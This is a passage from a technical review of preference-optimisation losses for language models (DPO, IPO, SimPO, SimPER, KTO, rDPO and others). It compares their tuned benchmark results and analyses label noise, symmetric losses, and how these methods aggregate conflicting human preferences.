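IPO did much better relative to SimPO when the search for β was wider. Meng and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 1.0, and IPO scored 11.8% on Mistral-Base, which was 9.7 points below SimPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues used the same base model and the same kinds of data, but found that the best β for IPO was 0.001. IPO then scored 24.5%, which was 1.5 points above their SimPO run. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but much of SimPO's earlier lead over IPO was probably due to the first search not trying β below 0.01.

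### Prompt bias and model capacity

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pairwise losses do better because they are unaffected by a model's prompt-specific bias, the average score it gives to the responses to a prompt. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves a pairwise loss unchanged but alters a pointwise one. With scores of 2 and 1, for example, the ASFT loss is 1.44. Lowering both by 1.5, to 0.5 and −0.5, reduces the loss to 0.95, although the model separates the two responses no better than before.

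Pointwise training therefore partly goes toward moving these averages. The proposed explanation is that this uses capacity the model needs for ranking difficult pairs. A small model on a hard task has too little capacity to correct the averages, so both kinds of loss perform alike. A capable model on an easy task can both correct the averages and rank the pairs. Between these extremes, correcting the averages takes capacity away from ranking, and the pointwise losses perform worse.

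Gorbatovski and colleagues showed this pattern in a toy experiment. They trained networks with one to eight hidden units to rank pairs of numbers, repeating each test with 1,000 random seeds. Without bias in the data, all losses reached the same accuracy. When they introduced bias by adding 0.9 to both numbers for half the prompts, pairwise losses did clearly better than pointwise losses with three hidden units, but the difference disappeared above four. The pointwise losses removed more of the bias, as expected. In the trained language models, scores varied more between prompts after pairwise training than after pointwise training at 8 billion parameters, but the results at 3 billion were again mixed.

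The account is plausible but hard to test, because there is no measure of a task's difficulty for a given model that is independent of the results. Gorbatovski and colleagues class Reddit summaries as easy and UltraFeedback as hard for the 3-billion-parameter model, and UltraFeedback as intermediate for the two larger models. These labels match their scores, but almost any pattern of scores could be explained afterwards by labelling tasks this way.

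The push on the averages is also weak at the values of β that worked best. Suppose the chosen response has a log-ratio of −100 and the rejected one −200. With NCA's best β on the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.0003, the loss pushes the chosen score up with a weight of 0.261 and the rejected score down with a weight of 0.243, so the net push on the average is only 7% of the push on the chosen score. With β at 1, as in the toy experiment, the chosen response would get nearly all the weight, so the toy experiment probably exaggerates the effect.

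NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero should take nearly the same first steps under Adam as DPO and IPO, and a very small β delays the point at which the five losses diverge. The capacity account relies on prompt bias to turn this slow divergence into a gap of four or five points, but prompt bias has not yet been shown to be enough.

If the account is right, the limits that pointwise losses and PRO put on likelihood displacement may come at some cost in ranking.

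### The same score in pairwise and pointwise form

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of the kind of loss is to keep the score fixed and change only how it enters the formula. Earlier attempts to organise the field, including RainbowPO, mostly vary the score or the margin and keep the pairwise form. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested both forms on the mathematics data, using AlphaPO's reward and then a score based on the ratio of the reference model's probability to the policy's.

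| Score | Pairwise, 7B | Pointwise, 7B | Pairwise, 14B | Pointwise, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaPO | 29.5% | 29.2% | 31.6% | 29.2% |
| Probability ratio | 26.7% | 26.4% | 28.4% | 27.5% |

The pairwise form won every time, by a small margin at 7 billion parameters and a larger one at 14 billion. However, the test puts the pointwise form at a disadvantage. The pointwise loss, which copies ASFT's, pushes the chosen score to rise above zero, but both scores are negative for every possible response. The chosen response therefore keeps at least half of its maximum weight, however well the model has learned it. Adding an offset to the score would fix this but would add another constant.

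Among the original eight, changing the score had less effect than changing the kind of loss. ORPO, which uses log odds, matched DPO and IPO, which use log-ratios. But the probability-ratio score was worse in both forms, so the choice of score can still matter.

### What β added to ORPO and ASFT

Neither ORPO's preference term nor ASFT has a β. Gorbatovski and colleagues added one by multiplying the log odds by β, so β = 1 gives the original objective. They kept the learning rate that worked best at β = 1 and varied β. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the best β raised the length-controlled win rate by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 points for ASFT. On Reddit summaries, the gains were 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 points for ASFT.

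The estimate of luck used for the earlier sweeps implies that the best of six equally good settings would score 1.8 points too high on average. Luck could therefore explain about half of ORPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2, but a smaller share of ASFT's larger gain.

The weights in ASFT suggest why it gained so much. In the earlier pair, the chosen response has an inverse perplexity of 0.333 and the rejected one 0.287. With β at 1, the loss pushes the rejected response's average log-probability down only 40% as hard as it pushes the chosen one's up, so training is close to ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses. With β at 0.1, the best value on this model, it pushes the rejected one down 86% as hard, so the contrast between the two responses accounts for most of the training signal.

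Across six combinations of model and task, the best β was always below 1 for both losses, ranging from 0.001 to 0.7 for ORPO and from 0.001 to 0.5 for ASFT. Leaving a constant at 1, whether explicitly or by omitting it from the loss, can therefore be a poor choice in every setting.

This bears directly on SimPER. The sigmoid of a response's log odds is simply its inverse perplexity, so the SimPER loss, P(y_r) − P(y_c), is the APO-Zero loss with log odds in place of log-ratios and β fixed at 1. A developer could put the constant back:

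L = σ(β log odds(y_r)) − σ(β log odds(y_c))

In the earlier example, the weight of a rejected response fell to 15% of its starting value. With β at 0.1, it would fall only to 69%. The effect on SimPER's performance is unknown, because SimPER was not among the eight losses and Xiao and colleagues did not vary this constant.

The results for ORPO and ASFT show that a loss without a constant might still benefit from one, though not that every such loss is bad. For SimPER, testing six values of β at four learning rates would take 24 runs on each model, a small experiment compared with others in this literature.

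### SimPER's lead and the published tables

SimPER is pointwise by the definition that Gorbatovski and colleagues use, and their results suggest it should trail SimPO on models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. However, Xiao and colleagues report that SimPER beats SimPO on all four of their models of that size. The conflict is unresolved, but it looks smaller given where the numbers came from.

Xiao and colleagues write that they thoroughly tuned every competing method. Their AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench results include 84 scores for the starting models and six competing losses, all identical to those in the paper by Meng and colleagues. Liao and colleagues reprint the same 84 scores in the RMiPO paper, along with the 12 scores for SimPER from Xiao and colleagues. The three papers therefore provide only one set of DPO runs as evidence that DPO is weak on these benchmarks.

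Copying published baselines is a reasonable way to save compute, but it makes each new comparison depend on how well the baselines were originally tuned. If IPO or DPO was poorly tuned in 2024, every later paper that reuses the score understates how well that method can perform.

The tuned results on Mistral-Base give some idea of what this could mean for SimPER, although the supervised starting models were not the same.

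| Loss on Mistral-Base | Source | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | Meng and colleagues | 11.8% |
| SimPO | Meng and colleagues | 21.5% |
| SimPER | Xiao and colleagues | 22.4% |
| NCA | Gorbatovski and colleagues | 21.5% |
| Cal-DPO | Gorbatovski and colleagues | 22.5% |
| SimPO | Gorbatovski and colleagues | 23.1% |
| IPO | Gorbatovski and colleagues | 24.5% |

SimPER scores about as high as the better pointwise losses do after tuning, but lower than the tuned pairwise losses. Its lead over the older SimPO run on this model is therefore consistent with the pattern that Gorbatovski and colleagues found. That pattern is a less convincing explanation for Mistral-Instruct, where SimPER led SimPO by 5.7 points and no tuned comparison of the eight losses exists.

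When Jang and colleagues reran SimPER for the IRPO paper, it scored below DPO. The result is a reason to doubt SimPER's default settings, but it comes from one group, which may also have used a learning rate that did not suit SimPER.

SimPER's rank on general tests varies even more between papers. On Llama-3-Instruct, its average rank is 1.7 among seven methods in the SimPER paper and 4.67 among seven in the RMiPO paper. These averages cover different tests and different competing methods, but the gap is wider on the six tests the papers share, because the SimPER paper ranks it first on all six.

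SimPER's average rank differs between the two papers mostly because they compare it with different methods. The RMiPO paper includes RMiPO and three adaptive forms of DPO and SimPO, which mostly rank above SimPER. If only DPO, SimPO and SimPER are ranked on the six shared tests, SimPER's average rank is 1.0 in its own paper, where it comes first on every test, and 1.67 in the RMiPO paper, still the best of the three. But in the RMiPO paper, DPO beats SimPER on three tests, which cover following exact instructions, hard reasoning and academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro).

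The papers also score the tests differently. On the graduate-level science questions, for instance, SimPER gets 31.7% in one paper and 5.9% in the RMiPO paper, probably because the latter subtracts what a model would score by guessing. Such a change affects ranks less than raw scores, but an average rank doesn't show whether a method lost by a tenth of a point or by ten points.

### An experiment with a known judge

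Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2 complicate all these comparisons because the judge that scores the final model is not the one that labelled the training pairs. A model might fit the labels well and still score badly because the two judges disagree. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, removed this mismatch by using one large reward model for both labelling and scoring. They treated its scores as the truth and compared how well each method optimised them.

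Sun and colleagues took 120,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and had a Llama 3 model write several responses to each. A reward model scored the responses. The highest-scoring one became the chosen response, and another, picked at random, became the rejected one. After training, the same reward model compared each model's answers with those of its SFT starting point. Sun and colleagues used separate prompts to choose constants and checkpoints.

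The RPO framework also accounts for how much better the chosen response is. It trains βΔ to match a target equal to a constant η times the difference between the judge's two scores. If the judge scores the responses 1 point apart and η is 1, the target is 1, which corresponds to a preference probability of 0.73. RPO becomes DPO if it uses a distance based on KL divergence and every target is infinite, and it becomes IPO if it uses a squared distance and every target is the same.

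| Method | 8B, chat prompts | 8B, AlpacaEval prompts | 70B, chat prompts | 70B, AlpacaEval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5% | 71.6% | 81.7% | 82.2% |
| SimPO | 71.6% | 72.0% | 79.6% | 77.0% |
| RPO, KL distance | 69.1% | 72.8% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| RPO, squared distance | 63.3% | 62.8% | 72.1% | 73.7% |
| KTO | 65.8% | 62.8% | 68.9% | 68.2% |

DPO, SimPO and RPO with the KL distance score nearly the same at 8 billion parameters, where each score averages three runs and has a confidence interval of one or two points. At 70 billion, DPO leads SimPO by 5.2 points on the AlpacaEval prompts, but each of those scores comes from a single run. RPO also uses the strength of each preference, but it did not overtake DPO.

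KTO is pointwise and did worse than DPO at both sizes, which agrees with Gorbatovski and colleagues. Its deficit on the chat prompts grew from 4.7 points at 8 billion parameters to 12.8 at 70 billion, so there is no sign here that a larger model has enough spare capacity for both jobs. Being pairwise is evidently not enough to make a loss good, because RPO with a squared distance depends only on the gap between the two responses, yet it was no better than KTO at 8 billion parameters. The squared form alone does not explain RPO's result, since IPO has the same form and did well in the other study.

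Using a known judge makes the comparison cleaner but narrower. The comparison measures how well a method optimises for one reward model's scores, including any bias towards length or formatting, since Sun and colleagues don't correct for either.

### Rankings that change with model size

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares methods on Qwen 2.5 chat models of four sizes, using pairs that the models generated from GSM8K's training problems. The table gives the offline methods' accuracy on the test problems.

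| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |

SimPO is the worst of these methods at the three smaller sizes and the best at 7 billion parameters. Li attributes the reversal to scale. The 7-billion-parameter runs trained only a small set of added weights, but training the 3-billion-parameter model the same way did not change the order of SFT, DPO and SimPO.

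These runs used fixed constants, though, so the reversal may reflect the constants more than the losses. Li lists a β of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5. If that β also applied to SimPO, the average gap needed to reach the margin was 5 per token, compared with 0.12 to 0.80 under the settings Meng and colleagues chose. No realistic amount of training would produce a gap of 5, so every pair would keep a high weight throughout. The 3-billion-parameter column is odd for another reason. Before training, that model answers 62.9% of the problems correctly when the scoring accepts any format, so a score of 10.7% mostly reflects how it formats its answers.

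KTO did slightly better than DPO at 1.5 billion parameters and worse at 7 billion. This is consistent with the idea that pointwise losses do worse than pairwise ones only above a certain model size, but it is weak evidence because the runs were untuned and tested only one pointwise loss.

Li also trained DPO and 19 alternatives at 1.5 billion parameters, with five runs of each. None was significantly better than DPO after a correction for the number of comparisons, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. The test could easily have missed useful gains, because DPO's own results varied so much that an alternative would have needed a lead of roughly six points to be significantly better. ORPO's average lead of 4.1 points was therefore not significant.

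The choice of loss also mattered only for the kind of problem in the training data. At 1.5 billion parameters, the best and worst of five methods, including one that uses reinforcement learning, were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K. The gap was 0.5 points on a set of harder competition problems and about 0.5 points on three general reasoning tests.

### The loss against the data

Changing the source of the training data usually has a larger effect than choosing between well-tuned pairwise losses. Sun and colleagues compared training on stored responses from the starting model with training on fresh responses from the policy as it trained. Both runs used RPO with the KL distance and four responses per prompt.

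| Responses | Judge during training | 8B, chat prompts | 70B, chat prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | The true judge | 70.2% | 77.1% |
| Fresh | The true judge | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Fresh | A reward model trained on the preference pairs | 57.3% | 52.9% |

Fresh responses added more than 8 points at both sizes, while DPO, SimPO and RPO differed by at most 3 points on the same prompts. Storing four responses per prompt instead of two made no clear difference, so the benefit came from the responses being current. Repeating the process for three rounds, each starting from the previous round's model, raised the 70-billion-parameter model's win rate on the AlpacaEval prompts from 85.5% to 93.8%.

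The last row of the table adds an important qualification. A developer who has only a set of human preferences can't get the true judge's scores for new responses and has to train a substitute. In this experiment, the substitute was poor enough to erase most of the benefit of training. Its scores kept rising while the true judge's scores fell, so offline DPO would have been a much better choice.

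Li's results also show that sampling new answers doesn't always beat DPO. A reinforcement learning method that sampled and checked new answers to the mathematics problems scored 58.0% at 1.5 billion parameters, 8.9 points above DPO. At 0.5 billion, it scored 32.5%, slightly below DPO's 34.0%.

Better labels help even when the responses stay offline. In Jang and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3-Instruct, relabelling the pairs with a stronger reward model raised the length-controlled win rate by 7.6 points for DPO and 7.2 for SimPO. Switching from DPO to SimPO raised it by only 4.5 points on the original pairs and 4.1 on the relabelled ones. Dokmeci and colleagues similarly found that, in mathematics, the source of the pairs mattered more than the loss.

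The supervised stage can use much less data with little loss in the final score. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained starting models on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat, then applied all eight losses at their tuned settings. With about 10% of the conversations (some 21,000), the final models reached at least 95% of their full-data score. A team following this pipeline could cut most of its supervised data and put the effort into better preference labels.

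## How well the trained models match human preferences

When better labels raise a benchmark score, one model has usually produced the labels and another has judged the results, so part of the gain may only show that the two models favour similar responses. Measuring how well a trained model matches human preferences requires human judgments.

### GPT-4 against human raters

In the original DPO experiments, Rafailov and colleagues had people compare three models' summaries of Reddit posts with summaries from a PPO-trained model that always chose its most probable next token. They also had GPT-4 judge the same kind of comparison with two prompts. The simple prompt was about which summary better covered the important information, and the other was also about which was more concise.

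| | DPO | SFT | PPO, high randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, human raters | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Simple prompt agrees with a human | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Concise prompt agrees with a human | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Two humans agree | 65% | – | 87% |

GPT-4 agreed with a rater about as often as two raters agreed with each other, so Rafailov and colleagues consider it a reasonable stand-in for human raters. However, people preferred DPO's summaries to the opponent's, while GPT-4 with the simple prompt slightly preferred the opponent's. The human win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 11-point difference between it and GPT-4's. With either prompt, GPT-4 gave the opponent more wins than people did in all three comparisons.

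Agreement on single judgements cannot show whether a judge's errors all lean the same way. If they do, averaging won't cancel them out, as it partly does with differences between raters. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 with the simple prompt chose longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. Asking about conciseness brought DPO's win rate closer to the human one, even though agreement on individual summaries fell slightly.

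The check covers one judge, one task and 6-billion-parameter models from 2023. Mahadik and colleagues found that two newer judging models agreed closely with each other, but this is weaker evidence of what people prefer, since two judges can share a bias.

Random errors by a judge would do little harm. If a judge reverses people's verdict on 20% of comparisons at random, a true win rate of 70% appears as 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%, or 62%. One method's ten-point lead over another shrinks to six points, but their order stays the same. A bias toward length or formatting can change the order, because different losses produce answers that differ in length and formatting.

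### Win rates on human-labelled data

People labelled the training data in Anthropic-HH, but a model usually still scores the results. Xiao and colleagues used SimPER to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on this dataset. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model's answers beat the dataset's chosen responses about 60% of the time, more often than answers from models trained with DPO, IPO or SimPO. In the β-DPO experiments, the same base model reached 57.1%, also judged by GPT-4, so SimPER's lead over a well-tuned competitor may be small.

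Liao and colleagues report a "win rate of chosen responses" of 64.8% for RMiPO and 61.8% for DPO on Llama-3-Instruct, averaged over the helpful and harmless parts of the data. This is presumably the same kind of comparison. The significance of the three-point lead depends on the number of test prompts. With 500 prompts, each win rate would have a standard error of about 2 points.

A win over the chosen response is easy to overrate, because that response only had to beat one other answer from an earlier language model. *Unified Preference Optimization* (Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu, 2024) gives an extreme example from another dataset, OpenAssistant. The prompt asks for the worst profane words, and the chosen response is a rant about hating human stupidity. A 13-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO instead advised against swearing in front of a general audience. Almost any judge would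 prefer the model's answer, but that win would be little evidence of how well KTO had learned people's preferences.

The starting model also affects these figures. Llama-3-Instruct is much newer than the models that wrote the Anthropic-HH responses and might beat many of them before any preference training, so the 60% for SimPER and the 64.8% for RMiPO don't show which method is better. They also don't mean that 60% or 65% of people were satisfied. Ferrara and colleagues used a more direct test, measuring how well the policy predicts people's choices on new pairs, but a policy that ranks existing answers well may still write poor ones.

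### Label errors under three kinds of loss

Human labels also contain mistakes, which affect the losses differently. If a share p of people prefer the first of two responses and 20% of the labels flip at random, the share of labels for the first response becomes 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p). The table shows the effect on three losses when the pair has many labels, with β at 0.1 for DPO and IPO.

| People who prefer the first | Labels for the first | DPO gap, without and with flips | IPO gap, without and with flips | SimPER push, without and with flips |
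|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62% | 8.5, 4.9 | 2.0, 1.2 | 0.40, 0.24 |
| 90% | 74% | 22, 10.5 | 4.0, 2.4 | 0.80, 0.48 |
| 100% | 80% | unbounded, 13.9 | 5.0, 3.0 | 1.00, 0.60 |

SimPER has no target gap, so its column gives 2p − 1, the factor that multiplies its gradient. When labels are flipped, the resulting share of labels replaces p. None of the losses favours the wrong response, because flipping 20% of the labels cannot overturn a majority. Under IPO's squared loss, the flips shrink every gap by 40%. Under DPO's log loss, they shrink the gap by a larger proportion when the preference is strong than when it is weak. When everyone agrees, the flips help DPO in one respect, because they give it a finite target that it otherwise lacks.

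However, most datasets have only one label per pair, so a fifth of the pairs are mislabelled. The outcome then depends on how much weight the loss gives these pairs once the policy has mostly learned the true preferences. Suppose 20 of 100 pairs are mislabelled, and the policy gives the truly better response a lead of βΔ = 3 on every pair. Under the log loss, each correctly labelled pair has a weight of 0.05 and each mislabelled pair 0.95. The 20 mislabelled pairs then have five times the total weight of the 80 correct ones, so training shrinks the policy's lead.

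Under the squared loss, a pair's effect on the update is proportional to its distance from the target, with no upper limit. If the target is 5 and the policy has reached it on the correctly labelled pairs, those pairs no longer affect the update, while each mislabelled pair is 10 away from its target. Both losses therefore give the most weight to the pairs that fit worst, which are often mislabelled.

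A bounded loss, such as the sigmoid loss σ(−βΔ), can behave differently. It weights pairs the way KTO weights single examples, so a pair has a weight of 0.045 at a gap of either 3 or −3. The 80 right labels therefore keep their four-to-one advantage no matter how far the policy has moved.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, trace this to symmetry. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals a constant K for every gap z. If a share ε of labels flips at random, the average loss becomes

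(1 − ε) × clean loss + ε × (K − clean loss) = (1 − 2ε) × clean loss + εK

If a loss is symmetric, meaning that ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is constant, then whatever minimises the noisy loss also minimises the clean one as long as ε is below 0.5. The loss doesn't have to be bounded, since a straight-line loss is symmetric and has no bound. The log loss is not symmetric because ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) grows with the gap.

The same algebra covers some losses from earlier sections. Swapping the two responses in the SimPER loss, P(y_r) − P(y_c), only reverses its sign, so the original and swapped losses always sum to zero. The same is true of APO-Zero. The algebra also covers KTO if its two weights are equal, each pair supplies one desirable and one undesirable example, and the reference point stays fixed. Liao and colleagues suggest that losses without constants may degrade on inconsistent data. By this algebra, however,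 SimPER should handle purely random flips better than DPO.

However, SimPER's optimum is the same whatever the size of the majority, so it discards information about how divided people are. With few labels, it can also strongly favour the less popular answer when opinion is almost evenly split.

Nishimori and colleagues prove that the best policy under a reward improves on the reference model as long as the reward ranks the responses correctly. They assume that a majority always prefers the response with the higher true reward, that the data cover every pair, and that the reference model gives every response some probability. The guaranteed improvement may be tiny.

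Random label flips are also easier to handle than systematic errors. Nishimori and colleagues mention an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's, regardless of quality. This annotator mislabels every pair in which GPT-3.5's answer is better, and this error rate exceeds the 0.5 that their robustness result allows. No loss can identify those pairs from the labels alone, because the annotator labels them the same way as the rest.

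### Versions of DPO that allow for noise

Instead of changing the shape of the loss, a developer can keep the log loss and tell it how many labels to distrust. Write L for the ordinary DPO loss on a pair and L′ for the loss with the two responses exchanged. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses

(1 − ε)L + εL′

This is label smoothing, which treats every label as only (1 − ε) certain. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, point out that it leaves the loss biased. If 20% of labels have flipped already, smoothing by another 20% lowers a unanimous preference from 80% to 68%. Their robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts the second term instead:

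((1 − ε)L − εL′) / (1 − 2ε)

This loss, averaged over random label flips, equals the DPO loss on clean labels. In the table's first row, it would bring the gap from 4.9 back to 8.5.

The weights show what the correction does to a single pair when ε is 0.2.

| | βΔ = −3 | βΔ = 0 | βΔ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| cDPO | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| rDPO | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.38 |

cDPO's weight turns negative once the gap is wide enough, so it pulls the responses back together, much as IPO does. The weight in rDPO never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.33 here. It keeps pushing on pairs that the policy has already learned, which undoes some of the protection that DPO gets from a fading weight. A mislabelled pair gets more weight than under DPO too. The correction works only because the correct pairs also get more, and there are more of them.

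Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the reward lost relative to the best policy is at most of order

(1 / (1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n)

for n pairs and a policy with d parameters. With 20% of labels flipped, reaching the same bound takes 2.8 times as many pairs, and with 40% it takes 25 times as many. The proof assumes a known flip rate that is the same for every pair, good coverage by the SFT model, and a log-linear policy, which corresponds to training only a language model's last layer. In their experiments on film reviews and Anthropic-HH, DPO got worse as they added flips and rDPO held up better than DPO or cDPO. Those flips were random, exactly as the loss assumes.

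In practice nobody knows the noise rate ε, so Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 0.05 to 0.2 as the usual range. The noise rate is therefore one more constant to sweep, although a symmetric loss needs no estimate of it. Nishimori and colleagues review other methods that add constants, such as Dr. DPO, which optimises for a pessimistic reweighting of the data.

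Low-quality responses are a separate problem from flipped preference labels. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), which introduced Dr. DPO, tested DPO on film reviews after adding low-quality text to the supervised stage only. The resulting model had lower reward at small KL divergences and caught up only beyond a divergence of about 10. Correcting for flipped labels would not have helped, because the preference labels were unchanged.

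Choosing ε also requires a judgement about whether people who disagree with the majority made mistakes or have different preferences. With ε at 0.2, rDPO treats a 62% majority as 70% and an 80% majority as unanimous. The second correction is right if the other 20% made mistakes, but if they wanted something else, it discards their preference. The labels alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

### One policy for people who disagree

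A single policy has to combine different people's preferences. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, divide people into types with different rewards and argue that the policy should maximise the average reward. They prove that DPO, with unlimited data, instead ranks responses by how often each would beat an alternative drawn from the dataset, with a random person as the judge. This is the Borda count from voting theory, which IPO maximises directly. It ranks responses in the same order as the average reward when everyone has the same preferences, but the order can differ when they don't.

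In one of their examples, three equally common types of reader choose among summaries.

| Reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, but under the Bradley–Terry model they win 50.3% of comparisons with short summaries and 50.3% with long ones. This is because types A and C both choose medium over short, and types B and C both choose medium over long. DPO therefore ranks medium first. Types A and B have much stronger preferences than type C, but once a person is nearly certain to choose one response, a stronger preference hardly changes the probability that they choose it.

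The Borda count also depends on which responses are in the dataset, and more data would not fix this. In another example with three responses, raising the third one's share of the data from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two DPO prefers, although nobody's opinion has changed.

Shirali and colleagues found the same effects in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 people on how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. With rewards estimated for each political group, the answer with the highest Borda count was only the second or third choice of every group, and a different answer had the highest average reward. A moderate change in the mix of alternatives also changed which answer had the highest Borda count.

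The average reward cannot be learned from anonymous comparisons. Knowing which two labels came from the same person allows an approximate correction to DPO. If every type of person labels every pair, there is a loss that finds the right policy, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. There is a proof that no direct loss of this kind can be consistent if it also uses the other pairs.

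### How much average utility a method can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how far a method can fall short by its distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A method with a distortion of 2 might deliver only half of the average utility that was possible.

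The paper's model has one prompt, a finite set of responses and people whose utilities lie between 0 and 1. Each person follows a Bradley–Terry model and prefers x to y with probability σ(κ(u(x) − u(y))), where the constant κ describes how consistently people choose what they like better. (κ is the paper's β, which is unrelated to the β in a loss.) The trained policy and the best achievable policy must both stay within the same fixed KL divergence of the reference model. The number of comparisons goes to infinity and the policy can represent any distribution, so DPO and RLHF give the same result.

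The central quantity is

D = (κ/2) × (1 + e^−κ) / (1 − e^−κ)

If people choose their least preferred response over their favourite 1% of the time, κ is about 4.6 and D is 2.34. The main results are:

- If each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below D when there are many responses. With more comparisons per person, the same limit applies to any method that rarely picks a response that loses to every other.
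- Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves D for every population, reference model and KL limit. It looks for a policy that no rival within the limit would beat more than half the time.
- Without a KL limit, the distortion of RLHF and DPO is at most D², but it is always worse than D and grows at least in proportion to κ when κ is large. This assumes that the two responses in a pair are independent draws from the same distribution.
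- With a KL limit and at least three responses, the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with κ. If the two responses in a pair are not independent draws, it can be unbounded.

A small example explains the first result. Suppose 19% of people value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 81% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. With κ at 4.6, every response, including A, wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. A's average utility is 0.19 and the others' is 0.08, but the labels all look like coin flips, so a method can find A only by luck.

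The exponential result depends on a mismatch between the data and the reference model, in which most comparisons involve a response that the policy can hardly ever give. The rewards of the responses it can give are therefore badly estimated. Some mismatch is normal with datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose responses come from other models. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the responses come from the reference model itself. These results are all worst cases and do not show that a typical DPO model loses this much.

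The theory also applies to the human votes used as the standard for automatic judges. Chatbot Arena fits a single Bradley–Terry model to votes from many users, and Gölz and colleagues conclude that its top-ranked model could be much less useful on average than another model on the list. AlpacaEval's 0.98 correlation with Chatbot Arena measures agreement with rankings produced by this way of combining votes.

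Knowing which groups users belong to can help. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train a policy that can respond differently to members of different groups. Their method uses one comparison per person and, with enough data, achieves D for every listed group at once, even when groups overlap. Smaller groups need more data. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1. In a test with human ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF. The method has not yet been tested on a language model's open-ended answers, and the developer must choose the groups in advance.

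### Whose preferences a sweep selects

Hyperparameters also affect how training aggregates conflicting preferences. Suppose 70% of people prefer long answers and 30% prefer short ones, and the reference model writes each kind half the time. At DPO's optimum, the trained model's log-odds of writing a long answer rather than a short one are logit(0.7)/β.

| β | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
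| 2 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 0.02% |

The human labels are the same in every row. With β set to 1, the model gives answers in the same proportions as the human votes, but at the usual default of 0.1, it almost never gives the answer the minority prefers.

A sweep can choose β by having a judging model compare the policy's answers with the reference model's. If the judge picks the long answer 80% of the time, the policy wins 56% of comparisons with β at 1 and 65% with β at 0.1, so the sweep selects 0.1. If the judge picks the short answer 80% of the time, the policy wins 44% and 35%, so the sweep selects the highest β available. The judge's preference therefore determines how much the minority counts, although no person's preference was used to choose β.

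Early stopping works the same way. With β at 0.1, the gap starts at zero and grows towards 8.5, so training passes through every mix of long and short answers in the table. When the gap is 0.85, 70% of the policy's answers are long, and when it reaches 3, 95% are. A judge that prefers long answers therefore favours a late checkpoint, while one that prefers short answers favours the first.

Serving only the majority may still be the right choice. If everyone cares equally, always writing long answers satisfies 70% of people, compared with 58% for the proportional mix. But if the people who want short answers care three times as much, always writing short ones gives a higher average utility. Developers can't tell which case they are in from the labels or the judge's score, but they can at least have people from different groups rate a few of the candidate models and look at each group's ratings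 before averaging them.
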